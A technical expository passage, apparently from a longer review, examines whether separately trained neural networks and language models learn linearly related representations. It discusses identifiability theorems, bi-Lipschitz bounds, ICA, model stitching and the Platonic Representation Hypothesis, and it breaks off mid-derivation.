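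Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings of $a$s followed by equally many $b$s, then gave them prompts that broke this order, such as *abaa*, and so had probability zero under the training distribution. On average, the models completed 43.7% of these prompts with equal numbers of both letters. Two other models, trained with extra examples that discouraged or encouraged such completions, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently. The loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%, which the researchers attribute to the *inductive bias* of the architecture and training, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others.

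These results concern behaviour rather than embeddings. Rare inputs can also affect measured similarity less than rare outputs can, because mean CCA on ordinary data gives rare inputs little weight too. The log ratios of rare outputs, however, can shape the embeddings of every common input.

### Equal functions in deep linear networks

Inductive bias might also explain why trained networks often agree more than the theory guarantees. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study a linear network that is simple enough to solve exactly. It computes a hidden vector $h=W_1x$ and an output $W_2h$, and is trained to minimise the squared error. They describe every pair of weight matrices that reaches the minimum.

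Multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse is a familiar way to change the hidden vectors without changing the output. But the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input irrelevant to the task, provided that $W_2$ gives them zero weight or cancels their effect. Two networks can then compute the same function even though no invertible linear map relates their hidden vectors. To illustrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues found an optimal network whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

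They then looked for conditions that would remove this freedom. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Noise in the weights does limit it, because the hidden vector multiplies any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$, so the expected loss increases with the size of both. The solutions that minimise this loss have hidden vectors that are unique up to a rotation or reflection and omit the irrelevant parts of the input.

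Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden representations but make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. Predicted classes can stay the same even when the probabilities change. However, Braun and colleagues also changed the similarities between hidden vectors while preserving the function exactly, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing weights.

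Unlike the models with permuted clusters, the linear networks make exactly the same predictions. Their representations differ in directions that don't affect the output, much like those of the non-diverse models described earlier. A preference for small weights would shrink the representations along those directions, but it wouldn't favor one permuted classifier over another when their vectors have equal lengths.

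### Does this affect language models?

Language models have far more dimensions than the simulated pair, but also far more labels. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, so the tokens can't all be equally far apart, as ten image classes can. With more dimensions, each token can have more neighbours, and each group of tokens that compete in some context restricts how the model can arrange them.

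The number of plausible tokens in a context probably matters more. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible. Suppose 20 tokens have appreciable probability in a context and the rest have almost none. Matching the 20 probabilities fixes 19 log ratios, which gives 19 equations for the 768 coordinates of $f(x)$, even if the unembeddings are known. The remaining tokens only need to have low logits. To determine the whole embedding from likely outputs alone, a context would need at least 769 plausible continuations. Some contexts, such as "My name is", may have that many, but most surely don't.

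The lengths of the vectors are also bounded. Normalisation fixes the length of the embeddings before the learned gain, and trained unembeddings are finite, so no real model reaches the limit $\rho\to\infty$. Bounded lengths keep every probability above a positive minimum. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that KL divergence then bounds how far apart the logits can be, but this bound is informative only when the divergence is about as small as the minimum probability. With 50,000 tokens, that minimum is at most 0.00002, and it is far lower for a model that makes confident predictions.

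A high floor on the label probabilities doesn't guarantee similar representations either. At $\rho=0.01$ the four-label models give every label a probability close to 0.25, and their KL divergence is 0.000025, but mean CCA is only 0.5. Similarly, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), which uses KL divergence to compare models, notes that two randomly initialised language models both produce nearly uniform distributions with unrelated noise. A small divergence gives little information about directions of the representation that barely change the logits.

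The best evidence that similarity can also be low in more than two dimensions comes from students that Nielsen and colleagues trained to minimise KL divergence from a teacher. Mean CCA between student and teacher was 0.58 with 2 dimensions, 0.42 with 10 and 0.52 with 50. However, on the two datasets with fewer dimensions, students trained to match the teacher's logits ended up closer to it even in KL divergence, so part of the low similarity may reflect incomplete training.

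Nielsen and colleagues have not tested language models, and they acknowledge that others have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. They suggest that something besides the loss, such as the early phase of training, may produce this similarity. If the argument from plausible tokens is right, two language models' embeddings should match more closely for "My name is" than for a text with only one sensible continuation.

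## Earlier layers, and recovering the true latent variables

The theorem covers only the vector that feeds the softmax, but much of the evidence about features in language models, such as the circles of weekdays, comes from earlier layers. Let $h(x)$ be the vector at an inner layer, and let $\phi$ be the layers between it and the embedding $f(x)$, so that $f(x)=\phi(h(x))$. As with the autoencoder codes discussed earlier, you can cube every coordinate of $h(x)$ and undo the change at the start of $\phi$ without affecting the predictions. The same is true of any other invertible function, so equal predictions put no limit on how nonlinear the relation between two inner layers can be. The last layer doesn't have this problem because only an inner product comes after it, and an inner product is linear in that vector, so it can't undo the cubing.

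Real layers can't compute every function, which restricts this freedom. If a ReLU network's weights lie in the open region that Grillo and Montúfar found, any network of the same architecture that computes the same function matches it neuron by neuron, up to order and scale, which is far stronger than linear agreement. They also cite a 1994 theorem by Fefferman showing that, under certain conditions, a tanh network's function determines even its architecture. But these results require exact agreement on every input, including meaningless ones, and they don't cover transformers. A few ordinary layers can also approximate a cube root closely, so the freedom returns if predictions only have to be nearly equal.

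### Upper layers that nearly preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues instead require $\phi$ to be locally *bi-Lipschitz* with constant $1+L$, which means that it changes the distance between any two nearby points by at most a factor of $1+L$, in either direction. Cubing a coordinate badly violates this condition, because it squeezes points near zero together and pulls large values apart.

Suppose two networks have identical outputs $\phi(h(x))=\phi'(h'(x))$, and both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are smooth, injective (different inputs give different outputs) and bi-Lipschitz with constant $1+L$. Suppose also that the inner vectors of each network fill a bounded convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. Then some rigid motion $U$, a combination of rotation, reflection and shift, satisfies

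$$\|h'(x)-U(h(x))\|\le c_m\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

for essentially every input. Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region and $c_m$ depends only on the dimension.

The proof composes one network with the inverse of the other, giving a map $T=\phi'^{-1}\circ\phi$ that takes $h(x)$ to $h'(x)$. Each of the two maps changes distances between nearby points by at most a factor of $1+L$, so $T$ changes them by at most $(1+L)^2=1+2L+L^2$. The same bound holds for distant points because the region is convex, so the straight line between them stays inside it and you can add up the changes along the line. No distance therefore changes by more than $(2L+L^2)\Delta$. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä then bounds how far such a map can be from a rigid motion, the only kind of map that preserves distances exactly.

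The square root makes the bound weak. If three points lie in a row at 0, 0.5 and 1, lifting the middle one by 0.1 increases its distance to each end by only 0.01, but every rigid motion leaves some point off by at least 0.05. Lifting it by 0.01 instead makes the change in distance a hundred times smaller, but the error only ten times smaller.

The constant weakens the bound further. The formula that Nelson and colleagues quote gives a constant of about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three, and the constant never decreases as the dimension grows. With $c_3=18.8$, the bound is smaller than the diameter of the whole representation only if $L$ is below about 0.0014. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the diameter, $L$ must be below 0.000014.

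### Is the condition plausible for a transformer?

Nelson and colleagues apply their theorem to GPT-style models by treating the embedding as the output. But equal predictions determine the embedding only up to a linear map $A$, and the proof requires the two outputs to be equal. If $\phi$ is the identity, then $L=0$ and $h=f$, so the inner layers differ by $A$, which can be far from rigid. At best, then, the conclusion for language models is approximate agreement up to a linear map. Normalisation before the output table can force $A$ to be a rotation, but it also maps a vector and its double to the same point, so $\phi$ is no longer injective on a region that fills all $m$ dimensions.

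A more basic difficulty is that all the layers of a standard transformer have the same width. A map between spaces of equal dimension that exactly preserves nearby distances on a convex region is a rigid motion, so when $L$ is tiny, the upper layers can do little more than rotate and shift their input. The theorem would then apply only to inner layers that are already close to rotated copies of the last one. The condition allows more kinds of map when $\phi$ leads to a space of higher dimension, as in the decoder of an autoencoder. For example, you can roll a flat sheet of paper into a tube without stretching it, although no linear map does this.

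Text also fits the other assumptions poorly. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its inner vectors are isolated points and can't fill a convex region. Because of attention, the embedding at one position depends on the inner vectors at all earlier positions, so $\phi$ has to act on the whole sequence at once.

You can test the distance condition locally with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$. Its singular values are the factors by which $\phi$ stretches small changes in different directions, and they must all lie between $1/(1+L)$ and $1+L$. Researchers call a network *dynamically isometric* if its singular values are all close to 1, and some design such networks because they train well. Nelson and colleagues cite *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that residual layers, which add their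 result to their input, have this property. But that paper is about a modified residual layer, which multiplies the added result by a number that starts at zero, so the network begins training as the identity map. Bachlechner and colleagues show that in the original transformer, neither self-attention nor layer normalisation can be isometric for all inputs, even with an ordinary residual connection. In deep transformers with random weights, they found many singular values that were zero to machine precision.

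Trained models don't look isometric either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last in each of four language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and fitted power laws to their singular values. Singular values that follow a power law fall steadily, whereas those of an isometry are all equal. However, each of these matrices links only one pair of positions, so none is the full derivative of $\phi$. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), the linear map that stands in for the first layers of Llama 3.2 has steadily fewer effective dimensions as more layers are included, which suggests that the layers shrink some directions much more than others.

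Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their condition is hard to test. It is much easier to refute the condition than to confirm it, because one singular value of the Jacobian of $\phi$ far from 1 would rule out a small $L$, but no number of samples can show that the bound holds everywhere. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for single blocks of Llama, OLMo and Gemma models on 1,000 samples per layer, and a similar calculation for $\phi$ could find such a singular value.

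### The autoencoder test

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem in a setting where they could control $L$. They trained pairs of autoencoders to compress handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two numbers and reconstruct them. All the weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation functions could distort distances. Those functions left positive numbers unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a constant $\alpha$. The decoder had three of these functions, so its bi-Lipschitz constant was at most $1/\alpha^3$. This bound is 1 at $\alpha=1$, 1.37 at $\alpha=0.9$ and infinite at $\alpha=0$.

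They trained ten pairs at each of six values of $\alpha$, and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs because they converged poorly. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the measured distortion shrank, and so did the mismatch between the two codes after aligning them with the best rigid motion. Pairs agreed well even when they reconstructed the digits badly. Separate autoencoders for each digit gave a similar pattern, so swapped clusters, like those in the classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues, probably don't explain the disagreement at low $\alpha$.

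This supports the predicted trend, but changing $\alpha$ also changes how linear the network is. At $\alpha=1$ the whole autoencoder is linear, and its best code is a projection onto the two leading principal directions of the data. That code is unique up to rotation and reflection for reasons unrelated to the new theorem. The experiment also can't test the size of the bound, because at $\alpha=0.9$ the worst-case $L$ of 0.37 gives a bound of more than twice the diameter. The team's measurements on pretrained language models used only the last hidden layer, so they don't test the claim about inner layers.

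### Fixing the axes with independent component analysis

Even when models agree exactly up to a linear map, their individual coordinates don't have a shared meaning. The two remedies described earlier, non-negative coordinates and added squares, change the model, while *independent component analysis* (ICA) works on the vectors after training.

Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so its points fill a square. A linear map turns the square into a parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, possibly a tilted one. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the distributions of the coordinates least like a bell curve. Along a side of the square, the distribution is flat. Along a diagonal it is triangular, which is closer to a bell curve, because adding independent quantities generally makes their distribution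 more Gaussian. The search therefore ends with the sides along the axes. The order and signs of the coordinates remain undetermined.

If both coordinates were Gaussian, the whitened points would form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Comon proved in 1994 that a linear mixture of independent variables can be undone, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

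ICA can make two models agree even if the coordinates it finds aren't truly independent. After whitening, equivalent models have the same cloud of points up to a rotation or reflection, so the best axes for one are also the best axes for the other. This works as long as there is a single best set of axes, up to order and sign, and ICA finds it. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two models agree up to a linear map with error $\epsilon$, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to order and sign with error at most $K\epsilon+K'\epsilon^2$. The constants grow if some direction has very little variance, because whitening magnifies its noise, or if the best rotation is only slightly better than nearby ones, as it would be in a representation with many nearly Gaussian directions.

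They also tried ICA on OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained decision trees to predict from its vectors whether a gene had been disrupted, and tested them on images from new batches. For the gene MTOR, the score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original vectors, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, but 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation. Trees split on one coordinate at a time, so the higher score with ICA is good evidence that its axes are useful. The experiment didn't test whether a second model would have the same axes.

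### When is the shared representation the true one?

Suppose that hidden variables $z$, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image through an invertible function, $x=G(z)$. The cube-root trick also works on $z$ and $G$, so recovering $z$ requires assumptions about the data, and agreement between models can't replace them.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that $z$ lies on a sphere and that each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ there. Within a class, $z$ has a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,v_c\cdot z)$, a round cluster that is tighter for larger $\kappa$. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

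$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\kappa\,v_c\cdot z)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\kappa\,v_{c'}\cdot z)}.$$

This is an inner-product softmax with $z$ as the embedding and $\kappa v_c$ as the unembedding. We can therefore treat the true process as the second model, as in Hyvärinen and Morioka's proof. If the centres are varied enough, a classifier of the same width that learns these probabilities exactly must have $f(x)=Az$.

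In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the learned embeddings explained 99.8% of the variance in $z$ when $z$ had 5 dimensions, but 82.1% when it had 20. It explained 65.5% when $z$ had 5 dimensions and the clusters were very tight. The data satisfied the assumptions in all three cases, so the shortfall comes from imperfect training or limited data.

Tests on less artificial images are harder to interpret. On dSprites, a set of simple drawings, a linear readout from a network trained only to name the shape predicted the shape's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.99, though a linear readout from the raw pixels already reached 0.92. The theorem can't explain why the network kept this information. dSprites has only three shapes, so the label probabilities constrain at most two dimensions of the embedding, and the shape doesn't depend on the position.

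For autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues assume instead that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian and that $G$ nearly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black frame satisfies the distance condition, since each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the autoencoder also reconstructs perfectly, ICA on its code approximately recovers the hidden variables up to order and sign. The method was tested on four standard datasets with a score for how well a model keeps the true variables in separate coordinates. ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised model scored 0.59.

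### Recovering more variables than the labels reveal

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study labels that depend on only some combinations of the hidden variables. They assume that the true log ratios are linear in $z$ and involve $r$ independent combinations of its coordinates, where $r$ is the rank from the discussion of the softmax bottleneck. If $m\ge r$, the best embedding is $Az$ plus a part that doesn't affect the predictions. If $m<r$, a linear encoder has to discard some combination that the labels depend on, and they prove that the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with $r=8$, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at widths 2, 4 and 6, and both were nearly perfect at widths 8 and 10.

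Even a wide model learns only $r$ combinations from the labels. If $z$ has more coordinates than that, the equations have many solutions, but *sparsity* can single one out. Suppose three hidden variables reach the embedding through the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and only one of them is nonzero for any image. If $Az=(2,2)$, the third variable must be 2 and the others 0. If two variables could be active at once, the first two could both be 2 instead.

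In general, Zhou and Klindt assume that at most $k$ variables are active and that the true combinations send no nonzero vector to zero if it has $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries. Two different sparse $z$ then can't give the same result, because their difference would be such a vector. They prove that the trained model's $A$ also has this property. The property is hard to satisfy when there are few labels. A ten-class classifier has $r\le9$, which allows at most four active variables per image if there are more than nine variables in total.

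They suggest that this explains why sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a network's vectors into interpretable features, succeed. But the theorem shows that $z$ can be recovered when $A$ is known, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn $A$ as well. In their simulations, a method trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. An unsupervised method reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active and did notably worse when more were active.

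Under a different set of assumptions, each neuron represents a single variable. The model has as many neurons as variables, the variables are all non-negative, and training favors low total activity for a fixed amount of variation within classes. A neuron that mixes two positive variables has a higher average activity than two separate neurons with the same total variance, so the solution with the lowest activity doesn't mix them. The proof also requires the variables to be exponentially distributed, with equal entropy in every class. In simulations, moderate departures from these distributions did little harm, but allowing negative variables made the neurons mix again.

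Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process underlies real data, and they suggest that no amount of data may settle this.

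## What comparisons of trained models find

The theorem is proven, but it may not apply to trained models. It assumes that the models make equal predictions, and if real training runs end far from that, it implies nothing about how their embeddings are related. Experiments therefore have to measure how much linear agreement trained models show and how nearly they meet the theorem's conditions.

### The first tests

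Roeder and colleagues began with a simulation meant to satisfy every condition. They drew points in the plane, divided them into 18 classes, far more than the three that $m=2$ requires, and trained a network with $m=2$ to tell the classes apart. They then relabelled the points with this network, so that any network of the same architecture could express the true distribution. (This works if the labels are drawn at random from the network's probabilities. If each point gets its most likely label, the true probabilities are 0 and 1, which a softmax can only approach.) Finally, they trained two new networks on these labels from different random starts, and the networks' mean CCA rose to its maximum within about 4,000 training steps. The design left only one condition open, that training find the optimum, and both networks came close to it.

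Their second test used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, matching the top patches of photographs to the bottom ones. Linear agreement between runs rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units). The representation always had 64 dimensions, so the models had equal $m$, as the theorem requires. But with limited data and training, they were not at a shared optimum, and 64 dimensions may be too few to express one. The trends fit the theorem, but they would also appear if better-trained networks reflected the data more faithfully. The experiment would favour the theorem over that explanation only if it showed that agreement rises as the models' predictions become more similar.

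The third test compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using SVCCA with between 16 and 768 principal components. Averaged over all pairs of models, the last layer agreed much more than three earlier layers did. The theory suggests this pattern, but the original theorem doesn't apply because the widths differ, and the extended version requires equal predictions, which these models probably can't produce. The earlier layers were also at a disadvantage because the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48, so researchers have to choose which inner layers to compare, and a poor match lowers the score.

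### Two runs of the same model

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of pretrained models with the same architecture, loss and training data. They aligned one model's vectors with the other's in several ways and measured the average remaining distance as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors. In the table, "reordering" also allows sign flips, and "rigid" also allows uniform scaling. For the ICA column, they applied independent component analysis to each model separately and then reordered the coordinates.

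| Pair | Reordering | ICA | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Each class of maps contains the one before it, so the error had to fall from reordering to rigid to linear maps. The sizes of the drops are more informative, and surprising given the theory. For language models, a rigid map does almost as well as a general linear one, even though theory guarantees only a linear relation. For autoencoders, where the theory of Nelson and colleagues predicts a nearly rigid relation, a general linear map has less than half the error of a rigid one.

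Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the Pythia models excellent, but the error of 0.131 is hard to judge because it is relative to the largest distance in the set of vectors, which depends on outliers. If the vectors typically lie half that distance from their mean, the linear map leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained. If they typically lie a fifth of that distance away, it leaves about 43%. Nelson and colleagues also measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which favors the linear map most because it has the most parameters.

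The Pythia pair has equal $m$, a shared vocabulary and probably diverse vectors, so equal predictions are the doubtful condition. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* tests it directly, using five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The KL divergence between runs went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gave nearly uniform probabilities.
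2. From step 16 to 256, the runs quickly became more alike, as each learned how common every token is while mostly ignoring the context.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context.
4. After that they slowly came together again, faster at the larger sizes.

At the end of training, the smallest models were about as far apart as they had been at the start. Where the next token was rare, predictions ended further apart than they had started, even in models whose predictions of common words had converged.

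In the third phase, each run got closer to the true distribution while getting further from the others, so a falling loss does not guarantee that runs become more similar. The second phase can mislead for a different reason. Two models that ignore context can agree almost perfectly in their predictions, but those predictions constrain only one dimension of the embedding, because each model has the same log ratios for every input and its table of log ratios therefore has rank 1.

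*PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty Pythia training runs, finds that token representations stay similar across random starts. It measures this by training probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, on a weighted mixture of all the layers. However, such probes can work equally well on two models even if no single linear map connects their whole representations.

### One model's vectors, another model's output table

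A more demanding test is to replace one model's embeddings with another's. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from one language model's final hidden states to another's, then decoded the mapped vectors with the second model's unchanged output table. The models differ in width, training data and often vocabulary, so the theorem does not apply to them.

On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, Llama-3 8B scored 58% by itself and Qwen2.5 7B scored 70%. Qwen's vectors decoded through Llama's table scored 68%, and Llama's through Qwen's scored 48%. In a second experiment with the same pair, the two cross-model scores were 70% and 58%. Qwen's vectors also scored 68% through the table of Gemma-3 270M, a much smaller model that scored 22% by itself, below the 25% expected from guessing.

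Gorbett and Jana conclude that the source model limits the result, and the scores support this. But the scores are weak evidence of shared representations, for the same reason as with stitched ten-class classifiers. With only four possible answers, a fitted map can learn to send "Qwen is about to answer B" to any vector that Gemma's table decodes as "B", whatever Gemma's own embeddings look like.

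Generating free text is a stricter test because the map has to work for thousands of tokens. Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of models on general instructions. The best pairs wrote coherent answers, which other language models scored at 4.0 to 4.7 out of 10, or 60–70% of the original models' scores. Human judges gave the good pairs 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good single models. Other pairs produced gibberish, which human judges scored at 1.1. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did poorly even when the target model was from the same family.

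Among the 23 larger pairs, the best predictor of quality was how often the two tokenizers split the same text identically, with a correlation of 0.898. Good pairs matched on at least 67% of tokens and failed pairs on at most 24%. The theorem requires shared outputs, which would explain this result, but the fitting procedure would explain it too. Gorbett and Jana paired vectors by matching tokens according to where they end in the text. If one model splits "unhappy" after "un" and the other doesn't, the procedure pairs a vector that predicts "happy" with one that predicts the word after "unhappy". A map fitted to such pairs would be poor no matter how similar the models were.

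They also argue that only the last one or two layers are compatible, because maps fitted at earlier layers scored 0%. But they decoded the mapped vectors through the output table, which usually can't decode even its own model's middle layers well. The earlier maps should therefore be expected to fail unless the target's remaining layers processed the vectors first.

### Stitching and feature transfer in the middle layers

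Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers. They stitched together models from the same family with affine maps and measured cross-entropy on web text:

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

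The best result is for GPT-2, where the small model's lower layers feeding the medium model's upper layers predict as well as the small model does. So affine maps can connect inner layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the weaker model in each pair, but that can't fully explain them, because both Pythia combinations and both Gemma combinations do worse than the weaker model in the pair does alone.

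The same maps transferred some features better than others. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma answer in a particular European language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with more success for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues also moved a sparse autoencoder's features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

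Maps between models from different companies explain less of the variance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used neutral text to fit linear maps between middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts used to test concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes still kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Evidently, a map can leave half of the variance unexplained and still preserve the direction a probe uses.

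The drop on concept texts matters because the matrix $A$ in the theorem is the same for every input. Gorbett and Jana found a similar drop with text-embedding models. When they fitted a map from Qwen's vectors to OpenAI's on the task's own data, a classifier of question types was 95.6% accurate on the mapped vectors. With a map fitted on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, its accuracy fell to 58.4%. Neither study satisfies the theorem's conditions, so these results don't contradict it, but a fitted map that works on one kind of text doesn't prove a general linear relation.

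### Why is a rotation nearly enough?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each word, they computed the direction at an inner layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They got this direction by multiplying the word's unembedding by the transposed Jacobian of the later layers, averaged over many texts. These directions describe how a layer's vectors affect the output, whereas most comparisons measure which vectors the inputs produce.

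They then fitted a map between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" also changes the probabilities of thousands of other words, so they checked whether a direction transferred from the other model had the same side effects as the model's own. In late layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 with the best linear map and 0.72 with a rotation. Rescaling each model's directions by their own variances before and after rotating raised the correlation to 0.77, so most of the general linear map's advantage over a rotation comes from stretching.

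*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives indirect support. It fits a linear map between two models' unembeddings, then uses the same map to transfer steering vectors between Llama-3 models of different sizes and between GPT-2 models. By the theorem this is the wrong map, because steering vectors transform by $A$ and unembeddings by its inverse transpose, and these are equal only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. The transferred vectors still had effects similar to the originals' in most cases, which makes sense if the models' representations differ by roughly a rotation.

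Murphy and Brostow show that normalisation fixes the angles within each model, which makes them meaningful to compare. They add that it can't make the angles match in two separately trained models whose predictions differ, so where the angles do match, something else must be the cause.

### Three explanations for the agreement

One explanation is a *shared optimum*. The models have come close to the same distribution, and the theorem then accounts for the linear relation between their representations. Another is a *shared bias*, in which the architecture and training method favour one solution among many. The third is *shared data statistics*, in which some patterns in the inputs, such as which words occur together, may be so strong that almost any encoder reflects them.

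*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* develops the third explanation. It supposes that models trained on similar data use one universal set of features, which each model compresses linearly into its own space. It concludes that an affine map relates two models if they use the same features with the same strengths. The derivation has a gap, because it requires undoing the first model's compression. The argument works only if that compression loses nothing that the second model keeps. For example, if there are three independent features, and the first model keeps the first two while the second keeps the last two, no linear map can recover the third feature from the first model.

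For two ordinary runs on the same data, all three explanations usually apply at once. Other comparisons can separate them:

| If agreement appears between | Shared optimum | Shared bias | Shared data statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| networks with random weights | ruled out | architecture only | possible |
| different architectures with the same data and task | possible | less likely | possible |
| networks with the same architecture and inputs but different tasks | ruled out | possible | possible |
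| directions that don't affect the predictions | ruled out | possible | possible |

Linear probes can do about as well on random networks as on trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes did much better than chance on every layer of BERT, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When a probe succeeds on two trained models, it may therefore reflect only the words in the sentence, information that a random network also preserves.

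Murphy and Brostow ran similar controls on their word directions. Across model families, the similarity of these directions in late layers was 0.78 on a version of CKA corrected for chance. It was 0.57 with random weights in the layers and the trained unembeddings kept, and 0.64 for the unembeddings alone. Much of the agreement is therefore present in the unembeddings, though training the layers adds to it. Removing the part that could be predicted from word co-occurrence counts and GloVe word vectors lowered the score only from 0.78 to 0.72, so by this measure simple word statistics explain only a small part of the agreement. Richer statistics are harder to rule out, because a language model's optimal output is itself a set of statistics: the probability of each token after each context.

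The near-rotations are evidence that a shared optimum isn't the whole explanation, because equal predictions alone would allow the linear map between two models to stretch the representation by any amount. Shared bias and shared data aren't enough by themselves either. The two-dimensional classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues had both, but their clusters still changed places between models. Their predictions were also far apart, as the shared-optimum explanation would lead us to expect.

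The best test may be to track how linearly similar the last-layer embeddings of different runs are through the four phases of Pythia's training. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' predictions move apart while each run improves. If their embeddings become more linearly similar over those steps, a shared optimum can't be the reason. If the embeddings move apart along with the predictions and come together again later, that would be much better evidence that the theorem is relevant than a high similarity score at the end of training.

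## The argument that a shared optimum explains agreement across modalities

Every comparison so far has been between models that take the same kind of input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, just as the networks see only images or text.

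"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several informal reasons to expect models to agree, such as that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once. It also gives a mathematical argument for one concrete version of the hypothesis. In this argument, models of images and models of text have the same optimum, so models that reach it must agree.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

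The argument starts from an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both kinds of observation are one-to-one, so different events give different images and different sentences.

A contrastive learner now trains on the images. Its positive pairs are two images from nearby times, its negatives come from random times, and a single encoder $f$ handles both members of a pair. By the earlier formula for contrastive learners, the best inner product is $\log\big(P(b\mid a)/P(b)\big)$ plus a number that depends only on $a$. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two observations:

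$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

It is zero if $a$ and $b$ occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so the extra number must be the same for every $a$:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c.$$

The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. One-to-one observation preserves those frequencies, so the images, the sentences and the events all have the same PMI table. The best image model and the best text model therefore have the same table of inner products, up to a constant.

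Equal tables force the embeddings to agree up to a rotation or reflection. Suppose first that the constants are equal. Take $m$ events whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix $N$, with $N'$ for the second model. Equal inner products mean $N^\top N=N'^\top N'$, so $N'$ is invertible too. Let $Q=NN'^{-1}$. Then

$$Q^\top Q=N'^{-\top}N^\top N\,N'^{-1}=I,$$

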